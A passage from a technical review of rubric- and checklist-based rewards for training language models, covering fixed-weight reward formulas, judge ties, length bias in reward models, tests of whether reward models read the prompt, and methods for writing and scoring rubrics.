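Viswanathan and colleagues also suspect that broad rewards teach a policy to attend to only part of an instruction. They point to "content" constraints, which narrow the range of acceptable answers to an open question. For example, a user might ask what effect strong economic data might have on the American central bank's interest rate decision, and add that the answer should consider inflation. A fluent essay can earn a high overall score without mentioning inflation. Checklist training helped most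 with these constraints, while training on either of two fixed reward models made the policy worse at them. They did not separately test whether partial attention to instructions explains these results.

### One pair of weights, two users

A short calculation shows a problem with rewards built from named attributes. Suppose two users ask what caused the 1929 stock market crash, but one wants a full report and the other wants a single line. The policy writes the same two responses for each user, a long, complete answer $L$ and a short, partial answer $S$. The scorer rates each response from 0 to 1 on completeness and on concision.

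| | Completeness | Concision |
|---|---|---|
| Long answer $L$ | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Short answer $S$ | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Let $w$ be the weight on completeness and $1-w$ the weight on concision. The rewards are

$$r(L) = 0.9w + 0.2(1-w) = 0.2 + 0.7w,$$

$$r(S) = 0.4w + 0.9(1-w) = 0.9 - 0.5w.$$

The long answer wins whenever $w$ is greater than 7/12, or about 0.58. At $w = 0.7$ it wins 0.69 to 0.55, even for the user who wanted a single line. At $w = 0.5$ the short answer wins 0.65 to 0.55, even for the user who wanted a report. No value of $w$ gives each user the right ranking, because the instruction isn't in the formula. Multiplying the scores or taking the lower of the two wouldn't help, because any fixed function of these four numbers ranks $L$ and $S$ the same way for everyone.

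The proof assumes that the attribute scores don't depend on the instruction. That is true of a word count, but a judge can measure completeness against what the user requested. For the user who wants one line, such a judge might give $S$ 0.9 on both attributes, and $L$ 0.9 for completeness and 0.1 for concision. With equal weights, $S$ scores 0.9 overall and $L$ scores 0.5. For the user who wants a report, the judge might give $L$ 0.9 for completeness and 0.8 for concision, and $S$ 0.3 for completeness and 0.9 for concision. $L$ then scores 0.85 overall and $S$ scores 0.6, so the same weights rank the responses correctly for both users.

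In fact, scores that depend on the instruction can absorb any change in the weights. Suppose the ideal reward is $\sum_k w_k(x)\,s_k(x,y)$, with weights that vary by instruction. A judge can reproduce it under fixed positive weights $w_k$ by reporting

$$\tilde{s}_k(x,y) = \frac{w_k(x)}{w_k}\,s_k(x,y)$$

instead of $s_k(x,y)$. Fixed weights are therefore harmless if the judge can rescale its scores freely to reflect what matters to each user. This is the defence of helpfulness again in algebraic form, and it leaves all the work to the judge.

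Real scoring schemes limit how far a judge can rescale. In the UltraFeedback scheme, instruction following is always one of four equally weighted marks out of 5. For the farewell message that should leave out the colleague's new employer, a charming version that names the employer might get 2 for instruction following and 5 on the other three marks, an average of 4.25. A plainer version that leaves the employer out might get 5 for instruction following and 3, 4 and 4 on the rest, an average of 4.0. The version that breaks the request scores higher unless the judge also marks it down under a second heading.

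Judges also have trouble setting aside their usual preferences when told to. *Omni-Reward* (2025) tests this with comparisons that each come with a criterion in free text. The researchers recorded which response each model preferred without the criterion, then separated the comparisons where this default matched the correct answer under the criterion from those where it didn't. Where they conflicted, accuracy fell by an average of 26.32% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are old, and the comparisons that a model first got wrong may also be harder in general. The result is a problem for both approaches, because it suggests that judges have default priorities that suit some requests badly and that writing down a different priority only partly corrects this.

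### Ties

GRPO and DPO learn from differences in score, so a judge that gives 100 to every acceptable response leaves the policy little to learn from. Ties and near-ties are common even with recent judges. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) had three open language models rate helpfulness from 1 to 5. The most probable rating was 5 for 55% of responses with Qwen3-8B, 69% with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 77% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also averaged ten sampled ratings per response from each of two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, but one still tied 27% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the other tied 36%.

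Some ties are correct. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also used, 1,911 of the 8,677 training preferences (22%) are ties. That percentage comes from different pairs and a different scale, so subtracting it from the judges' figures wouldn't give the number of mistaken ties. A tie seems right for the two sentences with "dense". Both do what the user requested, and the checklist judge scored them within a point of each other.

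Developers can break some ties without a rubric. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored the open judges by weighting each possible rating by its probability, so two responses whose most likely rating is 5 can still get 4.6 and 4.9. But this only separates responses when the difference between them affects the judge's rating probabilities. In the translation pair, 25 samples from the plain judge showed no sign of uncertainty about the garbled text. The tie disappeared once the judge had to say whether the text was an accurate translation. Ties probably become more of a problem as training continues, since a better policy writes more responses that belong near the top of the scale.

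### What fills a vague criterion

A rater asked only whether a response is "helpful" has to decide what the word means, and length is an easy measure to use. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* explains that people usually prefer more detailed and comprehensive responses, which are longer, so a reward model trained on their choices also learns to favour length. This is a reasonable guess about what an average user wants, but it fails a user who wants one line.

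Developers know about this bias and tell judges to ignore length, but their other criteria can undermine that instruction. The *IRPM* prompt warns against length bias but also asks, under "Completeness & Depth", whether the response gives a thorough answer. The judge prompt in *ConsistRM* (2026), another method for training judges, likewise says that length should not sway the evaluation, but suggests considering comprehensiveness and "detail richness". A judge following either prompt has to reward detail but not the extra words needed to provide it. Whether more detail is good or bad depends on the request, and neither prompt explains how to decide.

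In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how length affects a reward model with 9 billion parameters. They used a language model to make responses that people had preferred much longer while keeping each one's facts and position, then shortened the long versions without changing their content. A reward model unaffected by length would score about 50% on their comparison of the two versions. The ordinary reward model scored 24.6%, which they interpret as length bias.

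Tone and format can also affect the reward where fixed criteria don't cover the instruction. Lu and colleagues name an overly agreeable tone as another cue that reward models pick up. The broken web links that Anthropic's crowdworkers liked are an example involving format. Sometimes it's hard to tell what a reward model is responding to. Skywork scored one of the sentences with "dense" at 33.1 and the other at 8.0, although both satisfied the request, so the difference must reflect something the user didn't mention.

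### Do reward models use the prompt?

A reward model can lower its training loss without reading the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so rewarding any feature that tends to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones lowers the loss, even if that feature is just length or polish and has nothing to do with the request. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) divides the reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part. It argues that ordinary training widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses "while overlooking the prompts", and that the trained models may therefore judge responses to unfamiliar prompts poorly.

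The most direct test is to remove the prompt, as Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* with reward models that score solutions to mathematical problems. Removing the question changed the scores less than removing half of the solution steps, substituting a question from a different problem, or replacing the numbers in the original question with random ones.

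They then checked whether the reward model could still choose good solutions. A policy wrote several solutions to each problem, the reward model picked one, and the researchers recorded how often its choice was correct. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, across four mathematics benchmarks.

| Question shown to the reward model | Strong 7B policy, 16 solutions | Weak 1B policy, 8 solutions |
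|---|---|---|
| No selection, policy used alone | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| The correct question | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| No question | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| A question from another problem | 65.4 | 24.0 |

The question made almost no difference for the strong policy. For the weak policy, selection added 10.4 points with the question and about 7 without it. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models mainly check whether a solution is internally consistent. But the models did use the question when they had one, since a mismatched question removed the whole benefit for the weak policy (last row).

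All of these tests used mathematical reasoning, where a worked solution usually repeats the quantities in the problem, so a reward model can reconstruct much of the question from the answer. Other instructions can't be inferred from the response. For example, nothing in a farewell message shows that the user wanted the new employer left out, so a scorer without the request couldn't check whether the message followed it. The reward models in this study were also trained to predict whether a solution was correct, and may behave differently from models trained on human preferences.

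In a test of open-ended responses, Lu and colleagues compared a long version that kept to the topic with a long version that drifted slightly from the user's question but stayed polite and fluent. The ordinary reward model preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, no better than chance. The comparison covered only about a hundred responses, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Even so, this is a poor result for a model that correctly ranked 96% of the ordinary chat pairs on RewardBench, a benchmark of known preferences.

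Their remedy measures how well a simple decoder can reconstruct the prompt from the response. The decoder starts from a compact numerical representation of the response and predicts the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. Lu and colleagues trained it on 20,000 prompts with four responses each. Responses to the same prompt vary in style but should share what the prompt called for, so the decoder learns to rely on the shared part. Let $s(x,y)$ be the reconstruction error, which is low when the response fits the prompt. The reward model then trains with the loss

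$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)+k\,[\,s(x,y_c)-s(x,y_r)\,]\big),$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the extra signal. If the chosen response fits the prompt better than the rejected one, the term in square brackets is negative, and the model has to learn a larger difference in reward to reach the same loss. If the chosen response fits worse, perhaps because the annotator liked its length, a smaller difference is enough. After this training, the 9-billion-parameter model preferred the on-topic version 64.2% of the time, and its score on the length comparison rose to 48.0%, close to indifference. Its overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%.

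However, accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench fell from 89.73% to 88.24% for this model and from 83.24% to 79.05% for a smaller one. The right response to a harmful request is often to refuse what the user wanted, so a reward that follows the prompt more closely can penalize the refusal. Lu and colleagues had to switch off the extra signal in extreme cases.

*Poolwise* offers strong evidence that reward models use the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and scored each response under its own prompt and under four others drawn at random. Depending on the model, 88% to 99% of responses scored highest under their own prompt, compared with 20% expected by chance. A wrong prompt lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average. Rewording the prompt accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in scores, so the models responded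 more to its meaning than to its phrasing. The models also used earlier parts of a conversation, since the score of the final response moved by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations when the researchers showed only the user's last message.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also replaced every prompt with a single generic instruction such as "Please respond." On another set of human ratings, they compared each model's average score for a prompt with the average human rating. The correlation fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts to between −0.03 and 0.15 with the generic instruction, which means that much of the agreement between the models' scores and people's ratings depended on the prompt.

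*Poolwise* is compatible with the coin-toss result because the mismatches differ in size. A random prompt is usually about something else, and only a very poor reward model would miss that. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used prompts for related tasks, the penalty shrank by roughly a third to a half for five of the six models and stayed the same for the sixth, which already had the smallest penalty. Lu and colleagues' slight drift was an even smaller mismatch. A response that answers the right question but breaks one constraint is similarly subtle. None of these experiments tested that case directly, but the trend suggests that reward models are least sensitive to the failures that a checklist is designed to catch.

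### Deciding what to look for

Viswanathan and colleagues give a more general reason to expect weak signals from a plain judge. Reinforcement learning with a judge relies on the generator-verifier gap, the fact that a good response is easier to recognize than to write. A judge with a checklist only has to check whether a response meets each item, but a judge without a checklist must first work out what a good response to the instruction would contain, which is a large part of writing it. This makes the judge's task more like the policy's and narrows the gap. They add that writing several general prompts doesn't solve the problem, because that assumes a fixed set of criteria can cover everything.

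The argument is plausible for a question about dyspraxia and incident command, where listing what a good answer should cover takes some thought. It explains the translation pair less well. A model with 72 billion parameters should not need a checklist to recognize that a Spanish translation should be in Spanish, and the same model wrote the checklists. The judge seems to have had the right criterion available but failed to apply it until it appeared as a separate question. A checklist may therefore help both by supplying criteria the judge would not have generated and by making it check the obvious ones.

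A judge can also write its own criteria before it grades. The *ConsistRM* prompt requires the judge to list two to four criteria for a high-quality response and analyse both responses against them before naming the better one. The prompt is the same for every instruction, but the criteria can differ. Even so, four criteria are too few to list the six requirements of the mushroom question separately. The judge also writes a new list for every comparison, so it may apply different standards to two pairs of responses to the same instruction.

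## How is a rubric written for a single instruction?

A language model, often one larger than the policy, usually writes the rubric for an instruction. Methods differ mainly in what they give the writer. Some provide only the instruction, while others add sample responses, a reference answer, a source document or search results.

### What makes a good criterion

Viswanathan and colleagues require that a response be acceptable if and only if the answer to every checklist question is yes. A checklist therefore has to be comprehensive, covering most of what matters, and natural, adding nothing that the instruction doesn't imply. They also want each item to be objective and atomic, concerning a single aspect of quality. Such items are easier to check, and the researchers cite evidence that rewarding a bad response by mistake often does more damage in reinforcement learning than failing to reward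 a good one. In practice, they weight the items, so a response can fail a minor one and still score well.

Gunjal and colleagues add that criteria should draw on expert knowledge, reflect differences in importance and be self-contained, meaning that each item includes every fact the judge needs to check it. "Names the most sensitive scan for stones in the ureter" fails this test because it doesn't say which scan that is. Their version specifies a non-contrast helical CT scan. *QUBRIC* (2026), a method for designing questions and rubrics together, includes a similar rule in its prompt for rubric writers. The rule makes the judge's work easier by having the rubric writer supply the facts, but one mistake by the writer can then affect the score of every response.

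It's hard to write a rubric that is both comprehensive and natural. Users leave many expectations unstated, and an author that tries to cover them all will eventually include some of its own preferences.

### Writing from the instruction alone

In the direct method, a model reads the instruction and lists its requirements as questions. For the farewell message in earlier sections, it would probably produce the items about four lines and the new employer. The method takes little compute and needs no other data. Viswanathan and colleagues see a risk that the checklist will only repeat the instruction, which would make it less comprehensive and less objective. For example, few users would specify that a farewell message shouldn't sound glad to see the colleague go, so such a checklist would leave that out.

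The problem is worse when a good answer depends on specialist knowledge. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model writing a rubric from the prompt alone is limited to what it learned in pretraining. It tends to fall back on clarity, coherence and relevance, which are in effect fixed criteria. Qworld (Chen and colleagues), a more elaborate version of the direct method, expands a question into a tree of yes/no criteria until each one is unambiguous. This makes the criteria more specific but gives the model no new information.

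### Showing the author some attempts

Viswanathan and colleagues count an aspect of an instruction as a requirement if a response fails without it. To write a checklist of requirements, they prefer what they call the candidate-based method. Four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, first write responses of varying quality. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then reads the responses, writes a checklist of all the ways they could fail, and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. If the instruction is to write to a departing colleague, a weak model might write about her instead, which would prompt the larger model to include an item it could easily have overlooked. The team used this method to write checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chat models.

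To compare the two methods, the researchers used each to write checklists for InFoBench, a benchmark of instructions with several constraints. They rated the checklists for 50 easy instructions themselves, and GPT-4o rated those for all 500 instructions without being told which method had produced each checklist.

| Rater and method | Atomicity | Comprehensiveness | Naturalness | Objectiveness | Preferred overall (%) |
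|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, direct | 68.0 | 74.0 | 94.9 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| Researchers, candidate-based | 90.0 | 82.0 | 93.9 | 91.9 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 98.6 | 69.2 | 88.0 | 88.9 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o, candidate-based | 99.0 | 64.8 | 85.1 | 89.7 | 51.2 |

The largest difference in the manual check is in atomicity, which GPT-4o rated as nearly perfect for both methods. Viswanathan and colleagues say that the two evaluations agree on the direction of the differences, but on comprehensiveness the researchers rated the candidate-based checklists eight points higher, while GPT-4o rated them more than four points lower. Seeing failed attempts should help the checklist writer find requirements it would otherwise miss, but the only support for this in the table comes from 50 easy instructions.

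Training results give better evidence for the method. The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of checklist and tested it on three benchmarks. The InFoBench score rose by about the same amount with both kinds, from 78.1 to 84.3 with direct checklists and to 84.1 with candidate-based ones. The share of FollowBench responses that satisfied every constraint rose from 71.4% to 72.8% with direct checklists and to 75.3% with candidate-based ones.

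IFEval mostly tests constraints on format. The model's four IFEval scores averaged 77.3 before training, 75.8 after training on direct checklists and 78.6 after training on candidate-based ones. (The published average for direct checklists is 76.9, which doesn't match the four published scores.) Viswanathan and colleagues caution that small differences on IFEval are probably noise. They suggest that a model already trained to follow instructions has less to learn from a checklist that restates the prompt.

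Even candidate-based checklists can be fairly generic. For the question about how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service, two of the five items concern the subject (whether the text explains the effects, and whether it covers several of them). The other three require a logical flow (weighted 90), no irrelevant information (75) and concision (75), and would suit almost any question. The user hadn't mentioned length, so the concision item rests on a guess about an average user, just as a fixed criterion would.

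### Working from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues give the model that writes the rubric a reference answer as a substitute for expert supervision. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about as many science questions. Each rubric item has a label and a weight. Essential items have a weight of 5, and a response that misses one is invalid. Important items have a weight of 3 or 4, and Optional items 1 or 2. Pitfalls, which cover common mistakes and omissions, have a weight of −1 or −2. The prompt specifies 7 to 20 items, but the average is 7.5, so most rubrics must be close to the minimum.

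One question concerns a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the body. It gives several blood values, including a base deficit of −40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies 40 by 65 by 0.3 to get a full correction of 780 mEq, then recommends about 150 mEq because rapid overcorrection is risky. Six of the rubric's seven items appear here in shortened form.

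| Item | Label | Weight | What the judge checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicarbonate calculation | Essential | 5 | Applies the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 |
| Safe dosing | Essential | 5 | Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours |
| Partial correction | Important | 4 | Explains that a partial dose avoids complications |
| Step-by-step calculation | Important | 3 | Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq |
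| Patient data | Important | 3 | Uses the weight, pH, PCO2 and HCO3 values accurately |
| Overcorrection risk | Pitfall | −1 | Does not mention the risks of giving the full amount |

A judge with no medical training could apply most of this rubric, because it includes both the formula and the dose. The self-contained wording also ties the reward closely to the reference answer, so a response that argued for a different first dose would fail an Essential item even if a physician would accept the argument.

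Other items fall short of the stated ideals. The two calculation items overlap, so a response that writes out the arithmetic earns credit twice, and the item on patient data combines four values. The pitfall is a more serious problem because it describes the omission of a warning. Gunjal and colleagues explain that they phrase pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that satisfying one raises the reward. But in their prompt they tell the rubric's author to begin pitfalls with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". If a judge took the item literally and the formula counted it as a success, a response would score higher by leaving out the warning.

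When the reference answer is short, the model writing the rubric has to supply most of the criteria itself. For a question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, the reference answer is one sentence naming ethanol. The rubric again has seven items, and only one checks that conclusion. The others cover topics such as polarity, the relevance of solubility constants and the chemical properties of the substances, which o3-mini must have taken from the question or its own knowledge. The question also asks about "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of emulsifiers, and the rubric includes an Important item on how immulcifiers change solubility.

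### Writing the question and the rubric together

The methods above start with an instruction that already exists. In *QUBRIC*, Chen and colleagues argue that this approach is limited because open-ended questions lead to under-constrained rubrics, and improving the rubric alone won't fix this problem. If a question could have a hundred good answers, no short list of facts can identify them.

ARES, a method from Li and colleagues, avoids the problem by producing the question, a reference answer and the rubric in a single pass from one document. The pipeline starts with about 100 million tokens of pretraining text, mostly from the web. A language model discards documents that are low quality or lack context. Another assigns each remaining document to one of ten domains and proposes up to three personas who might ask about it. A medical article could yield questions for a medical professional,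 a psychology student and a family caregiver, each expecting a different level of detail.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then writes the question, answer and rubric, with more criteria for harder questions. Li and colleagues instruct it to write criteria that describe the fact, reasoning step or mistake to check for, and not to require particular wording unless the task is about wording. Next, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks that the question makes sense without the document and doesn't give the answer away, and that the answer is faithful to the document. It also checks that the rubric covers the key requirements and that the weights vary enough. The pipeline kept 71.6% of its output, or 101,847 examples. Social science and technology are the largest domains, with over 18,000 examples each, while mathematics has 930.

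These checks establish that an answer agrees with its source, but the source may be wrong or one-sided. In a sample rubric on a medical question, a response gains 10 points for identifying the herpes simplex virus HSV-1 and loses 10 for omitting the distinction between two amino acids, arginine and lysine. These equal weights came from the document and Gemini. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may encode biases from the documents and from the models that wrote the rubrics. The range of questions is also limited because each must have an answer in a document, so few are likely to resemble a request for a farewell message.

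### Rubrics by experts

Experts can write criteria from their own experience. The best-known example is HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. Chen and colleagues list later collections for law, finance and other professions. For two of these, PRBench and ProfBench, experts wrote the criteria without help from a language model.

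Writing rubrics by hand is hard to scale because it takes so much expert time. HealthBench physicians wrote an average of about 185 criteria each. At that rate, the 1.1 million criteria in the ARES dataset would take about 6,000 physicians. Some teams therefore have a model draft the rubric and experts correct it once, after which model judges do all the scoring. In a study of this kind described by Chen and colleagues, sharing a rubric also significantly improved agreement among the human raters.

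Expert rubrics also vary in quality. *Rubricon* (2026) presents a method for generating and refining rubrics and compares the output with expert rubrics from four benchmarks. Its researchers chose these benchmarks after reviewing many expert rubrics, and left out many other datasets.

### Research before writing

Mei and colleagues treat writing a rubric as a research task. In their method, DR-Rubric, a model searches for information about the instruction over several rounds, basing later queries on earlier results. It looks for anything a good answer would have to take into account, such as facts, structural constraints and common mistakes. It then condenses this evidence into atomic constraints, up to a set maximum, each of which should be traceable to something it found. One of their examples requires a response to cover at least two efficient methods for attention, the operation that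 relates the tokens of a text to one another. Another forbids claiming that standard attention runs in $O(n \log n)$ time. All the constraints carry equal weight.

One study compared rubrics from different sources by using them to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. With rubrics written by GPT-5, the model did well on research tasks, scoring 73.7 on ResearchQA and 43.0 on DeepResearchBench. With rubrics written by Gemini, it did better on LocalSearchBench and had the most balanced results overall.

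The policy then wrote its own rubrics, without using a larger model. After one round, it did better on tests of expert reasoning than the version trained on GPT-5's rubrics, but got worse at research tasks. After two more rounds, it recovered much of that loss and reached the best overall performance. By then it had trained for three rounds on the same 1,000 examples, while the versions trained on GPT-5's or Gemini's rubrics had trained for only one, so the extra training may account for some of the gain.

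Retrieving expert-written rubrics for similar questions is a simpler way to bring in outside knowledge. *RubricRAG* (2026) tests this on HealthBench and a set of rubrics for research questions. Without examples, models captured some of the general intent of the human rubrics but missed their finer structure and clinically grounded criteria. A few fixed examples helped modestly, and retrieved ones helped more. Fine-tuning a model on human rubrics also worked well, better than reinforcement learning did. However, these results measure how closely a generated rubric matches a human one in wording and meaning, which is what fine-tuning on human rubrics trains a model to do. A rubric with different items might rank responses just as well.

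### Explaining a preference

Contrastive methods start with two responses of unequal quality, and the rubric's author works out what makes one better. *OpenRubrics* (2025) gives the author the instruction, the response that annotators chose and the one they rejected. *CDRRM* (2026) first summarizes each response in a profile, then has a large model write a short rubric that best explains the difference. Both filter the rubrics for consistency with the original preference. In *CDRRM*, a model judges the same pair again using only the new rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the model picks the wrong response. The remaining rubrics become training data for a smaller model that writes rubrics.

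This filter is a weak test because many rubrics are consistent with the same choice. If the chosen response is longer, an item that rewards "comprehensive detail" will favor it, even if the annotator preferred it for another reason. Contrastive rubrics can therefore reproduce the biases of the preference data, including the preference for length that reward models learn, though the bias would then be written in the rubric.

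*QUBRIC* needs no human preferences. It prompts a language model to write the rubric by comparing a response from a strong teacher model with a weaker one from the policy. The rubric-writing model lists as Critical every explicit constraint in the question and anything the better response does well that the worse one lacks. The prompt also tells it to treat content common to both responses as Critical, because such content is "likely essential". The teacher and the policy might share a bad habit, such as opening with a summary nobody requested, and this rule would then make it a requirement.

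A bad rubric can lead a judge to the wrong answer, so *C2* (2026) trains a judge to recognize one. Its rubric generator learns by DPO from pairs of helpful and misleading rubrics. Its judge labels a rubric as helpful or misleading before comparing the responses. If the label is "misleading", the judge compares them again without the rubric. Most methods lack this fallback, but it depends on the judge being able to compare responses reasonably well without a rubric.

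### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric written before training may stop being useful once the policy reliably satisfies its items, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward. Some methods therefore train the model that writes the rubric or revise the rubric along with the policy.

Chen and colleagues describe several methods for writing rubrics. Rubric-ARM alternates between training a judge to match known preferences and training a rubric writer to produce criteria that help the judge tell responses apart, keeping one fixed while the other learns. EvoLM trains a single model to write rubrics and answer instructions, improving both abilities together. OnlineRubrics writes new criteria at each training step by comparing the current policy's responses with those of a reference policy.

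If a rubric keeps adapting to the policy, it may drift towards whatever the policy already does. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) try to prevent this by treating the initial rubric as an anchor. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric should reward asking where the patient lives, but if the item reads "considers the patient's location", a response that only notes regional differences can earn the credit. The policy's responses show that this wording is too loose, and the item can then be revised to "asks for the patient's location".

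A revision may clarify a requirement but not replace it. Fan and Yoon accept a revision only if it brings the scores closer to reference judgments on separate cases and passes a check that the meaning hasn't changed. They also pair each prompt with a version that changes one relevant fact, such as an age of 60 instead of 40, and record which criteria should change. Their models scored 6 to 20 percentage points higher on PubMedQA, a medical question-answering benchmark, than models trained with a static judge. But Fan and Yoon also changed how the judge gives credit and added a separate reward for answering questions, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the revisions.

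### What a better rubric is worth

Gunjal and colleagues compared several sources of rubrics. They trained the same model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, tested it on 1,000 others, and scored the test with the physicians' rubrics.

| Source of the reward | Score on the test prompts |
|---|---|
| Judge with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
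| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the model a reference answer raised the score for its rubrics by 3.9 points, to slightly above the score for physicians' rubrics. The model still relied on experts, since clinicians had approved the reference answers in HealthBench. The experiment shows that a good model can turn an expert's answer into a rubric about as useful as one experts write. This is useful because an answer may take less effort to write than a list of weighted criteria.

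The smaller differences are less informative. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric "significantly surpasses" the judge given a reference answer, but the scores are 32.0% and 31.7%, with no error bars. In a separate experiment on parts of a rubric, they report 37.2% for what appears to be the same configuration that scored 35.9% here. Unless the two configurations differ in some unstated way, scores can vary by more than a point between runs, so neither the 0.3-point lead nor the 1.1-point difference between physicians and the model is strong evidence of a real difference.

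That separate experiment also casts doubt on two of their ideals. The score stayed at 37.2% without the pitfalls and rose to 38.8% without the importance labels. It fell to 34.9% when only the Essential items were used, so covering more criteria may matter more than labelling their importance. They suspect that pitfalls added nothing because predicting a model's most important mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise.

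Which model wrote the rubrics made a modest difference. Without reference answers, rubrics by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, while those by o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini and three Qwen models led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%, too close to rank these five easily. Rubrics by the smallest Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, led to a slightly higher score than those by the one with 32 billion.

*RubricBench* (2026) points to a much larger gap between models and people. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses with known preferences, and an expert wrote a yes/no rubric for each pair from the instruction alone. Chen and colleagues report that replacing model-written rubrics with these human ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The models' rubrics focused on surface features such as format and length and neglected implicit constraints, such as whether a task was feasible or safe. Giving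 the models more computation when writing rubrics didn't close the gap.

The two results are compatible. *RubricBench* deliberately uses pairs in which length, formatting and similar cues favour the worse response, so a rubric that focuses on those cues will do especially badly. In the HealthBench experiment, the physicians' rubrics also beat the model-written ones by 2.8 points when the model had no reference answer. A shallow rubric probably does less harm on an average training prompt than on a *RubricBench* pair.

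*Rubricon* compares a generated rubric with an expert one by scoring the same responses with both and measuring how closely the two rankings agree. This is more practical than comparing the rubrics' wording, because two rubrics with few items in common can still produce the same ranking, and the ranking matters more for training than the items do.

### The author's standards

Whoever writes a rubric decides what counts as a good response. In the checklist method, the judge is instructed to answer the question about each item and "ignore other aspects of response quality not implied by the question", so anything the checklist omits has no direct effect on that judge's score unless the universal requirement covers it. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both writes the checklists and judges the responses, so there is no second model to catch omissions.

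The user who wrote an instruction normally has no say in its rubric. Chen and colleagues mention two exceptions. PARL infers a personal rubric from a user's past interactions, and ARCANE draws out people's preferences in a dialogue and turns them into criteria that can change later. In the large training sets, a model such as GPT-4o or Gemini fills in what the user left unsaid, and the policy learns that model's idea of what the user would want.

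People can read a rubric, unlike the weights of a reward model. But reading all the criteria in the ARES dataset at ten seconds each would take one person more than 3,000 hours, so in practice developers can check only a sample.

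## How does a rubric become a reward?

A rubric contains several criteria, but training needs one number per response. A grader has to judge how well the response meets each criterion, and a rule has to combine those judgments. Suppose a user asks a model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, in under 80 words and without the word "scattering". The rubric says the response should give the correct cause (weight 5), stay under 80 words (weight 3), suit a ten-year-old (weight 3) and avoid the banned word (weight 2).

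The policy writes four responses. A meets every requirement. B gets the physics right but takes 200 words, uses terms few children know and mentions "scattering". C is as good as A except that it uses the banned word once. D is short and simple and avoids the word, but it claims that the sky reflects the blue of the sea.

### Judging one item at a time

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics. The toolkit calls the judge separately for each item, because a judge that considers several qualities at once tends to conflate them. For example, it might grade D's physics too leniently because the wording is simple. The judge must also briefly explain each verdict, and it may answer that it cannot assess an item. The developer decides in advance whether to exclude such an item from the score or assign it a value.

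In their version with separate verdicts, Gunjal and colleagues have the judge answer yes or no on each item, while Viswanathan and colleagues ask for a score from 0 to 100. In their prompt, 75 is for text that a professional would accept but could still improve, and 0 is for text with any error that critically undermines the item. A graded score can separate an explanation slightly too hard for a ten-year-old from one written for physicists, whereas a yes/no verdict fails both.

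Graded scores are also noisy, so Viswanathan and colleagues average 25 of them per item. If single scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 20 points, the mean of 25 would have a standard error of $20/\sqrt{25} = 4$ points, and the mean of 5 would have one of about 9. Averaging does not reduce errors that the samples share. For example, a judge that treats the story about the sea as true will give D high marks for correctness all 25 times.

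Judges can give consistent verdicts that are wrong. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) collected three yes/no verdicts from GPT-5.5 for each item and response, and on average only 1.27% differed from the majority. Agreement with people is lower, at least for smaller models. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on chemistry exam answers already graded by people, and its verdicts matched theirs in 78.0% of 819 decisions, or 80.7% when given five graded examples.

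Some rubric items are harder to judge than others. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the same research reports, the two models disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis but on only 14 to 15% of verdicts about enumeration and depth. Their toolkit can have several models vote, which may cancel out mistakes peculiar to one model, whereas asking GPT-5.5 the same question again would rarely change its answer.

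### Checking items with code

Two of the four items about the sky require no judgment, so a few lines of code can check them by counting the words and searching for "scattering". A language model may do these checks badly. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, Gemini 3 Flash recognized 70% of the responses labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too long.

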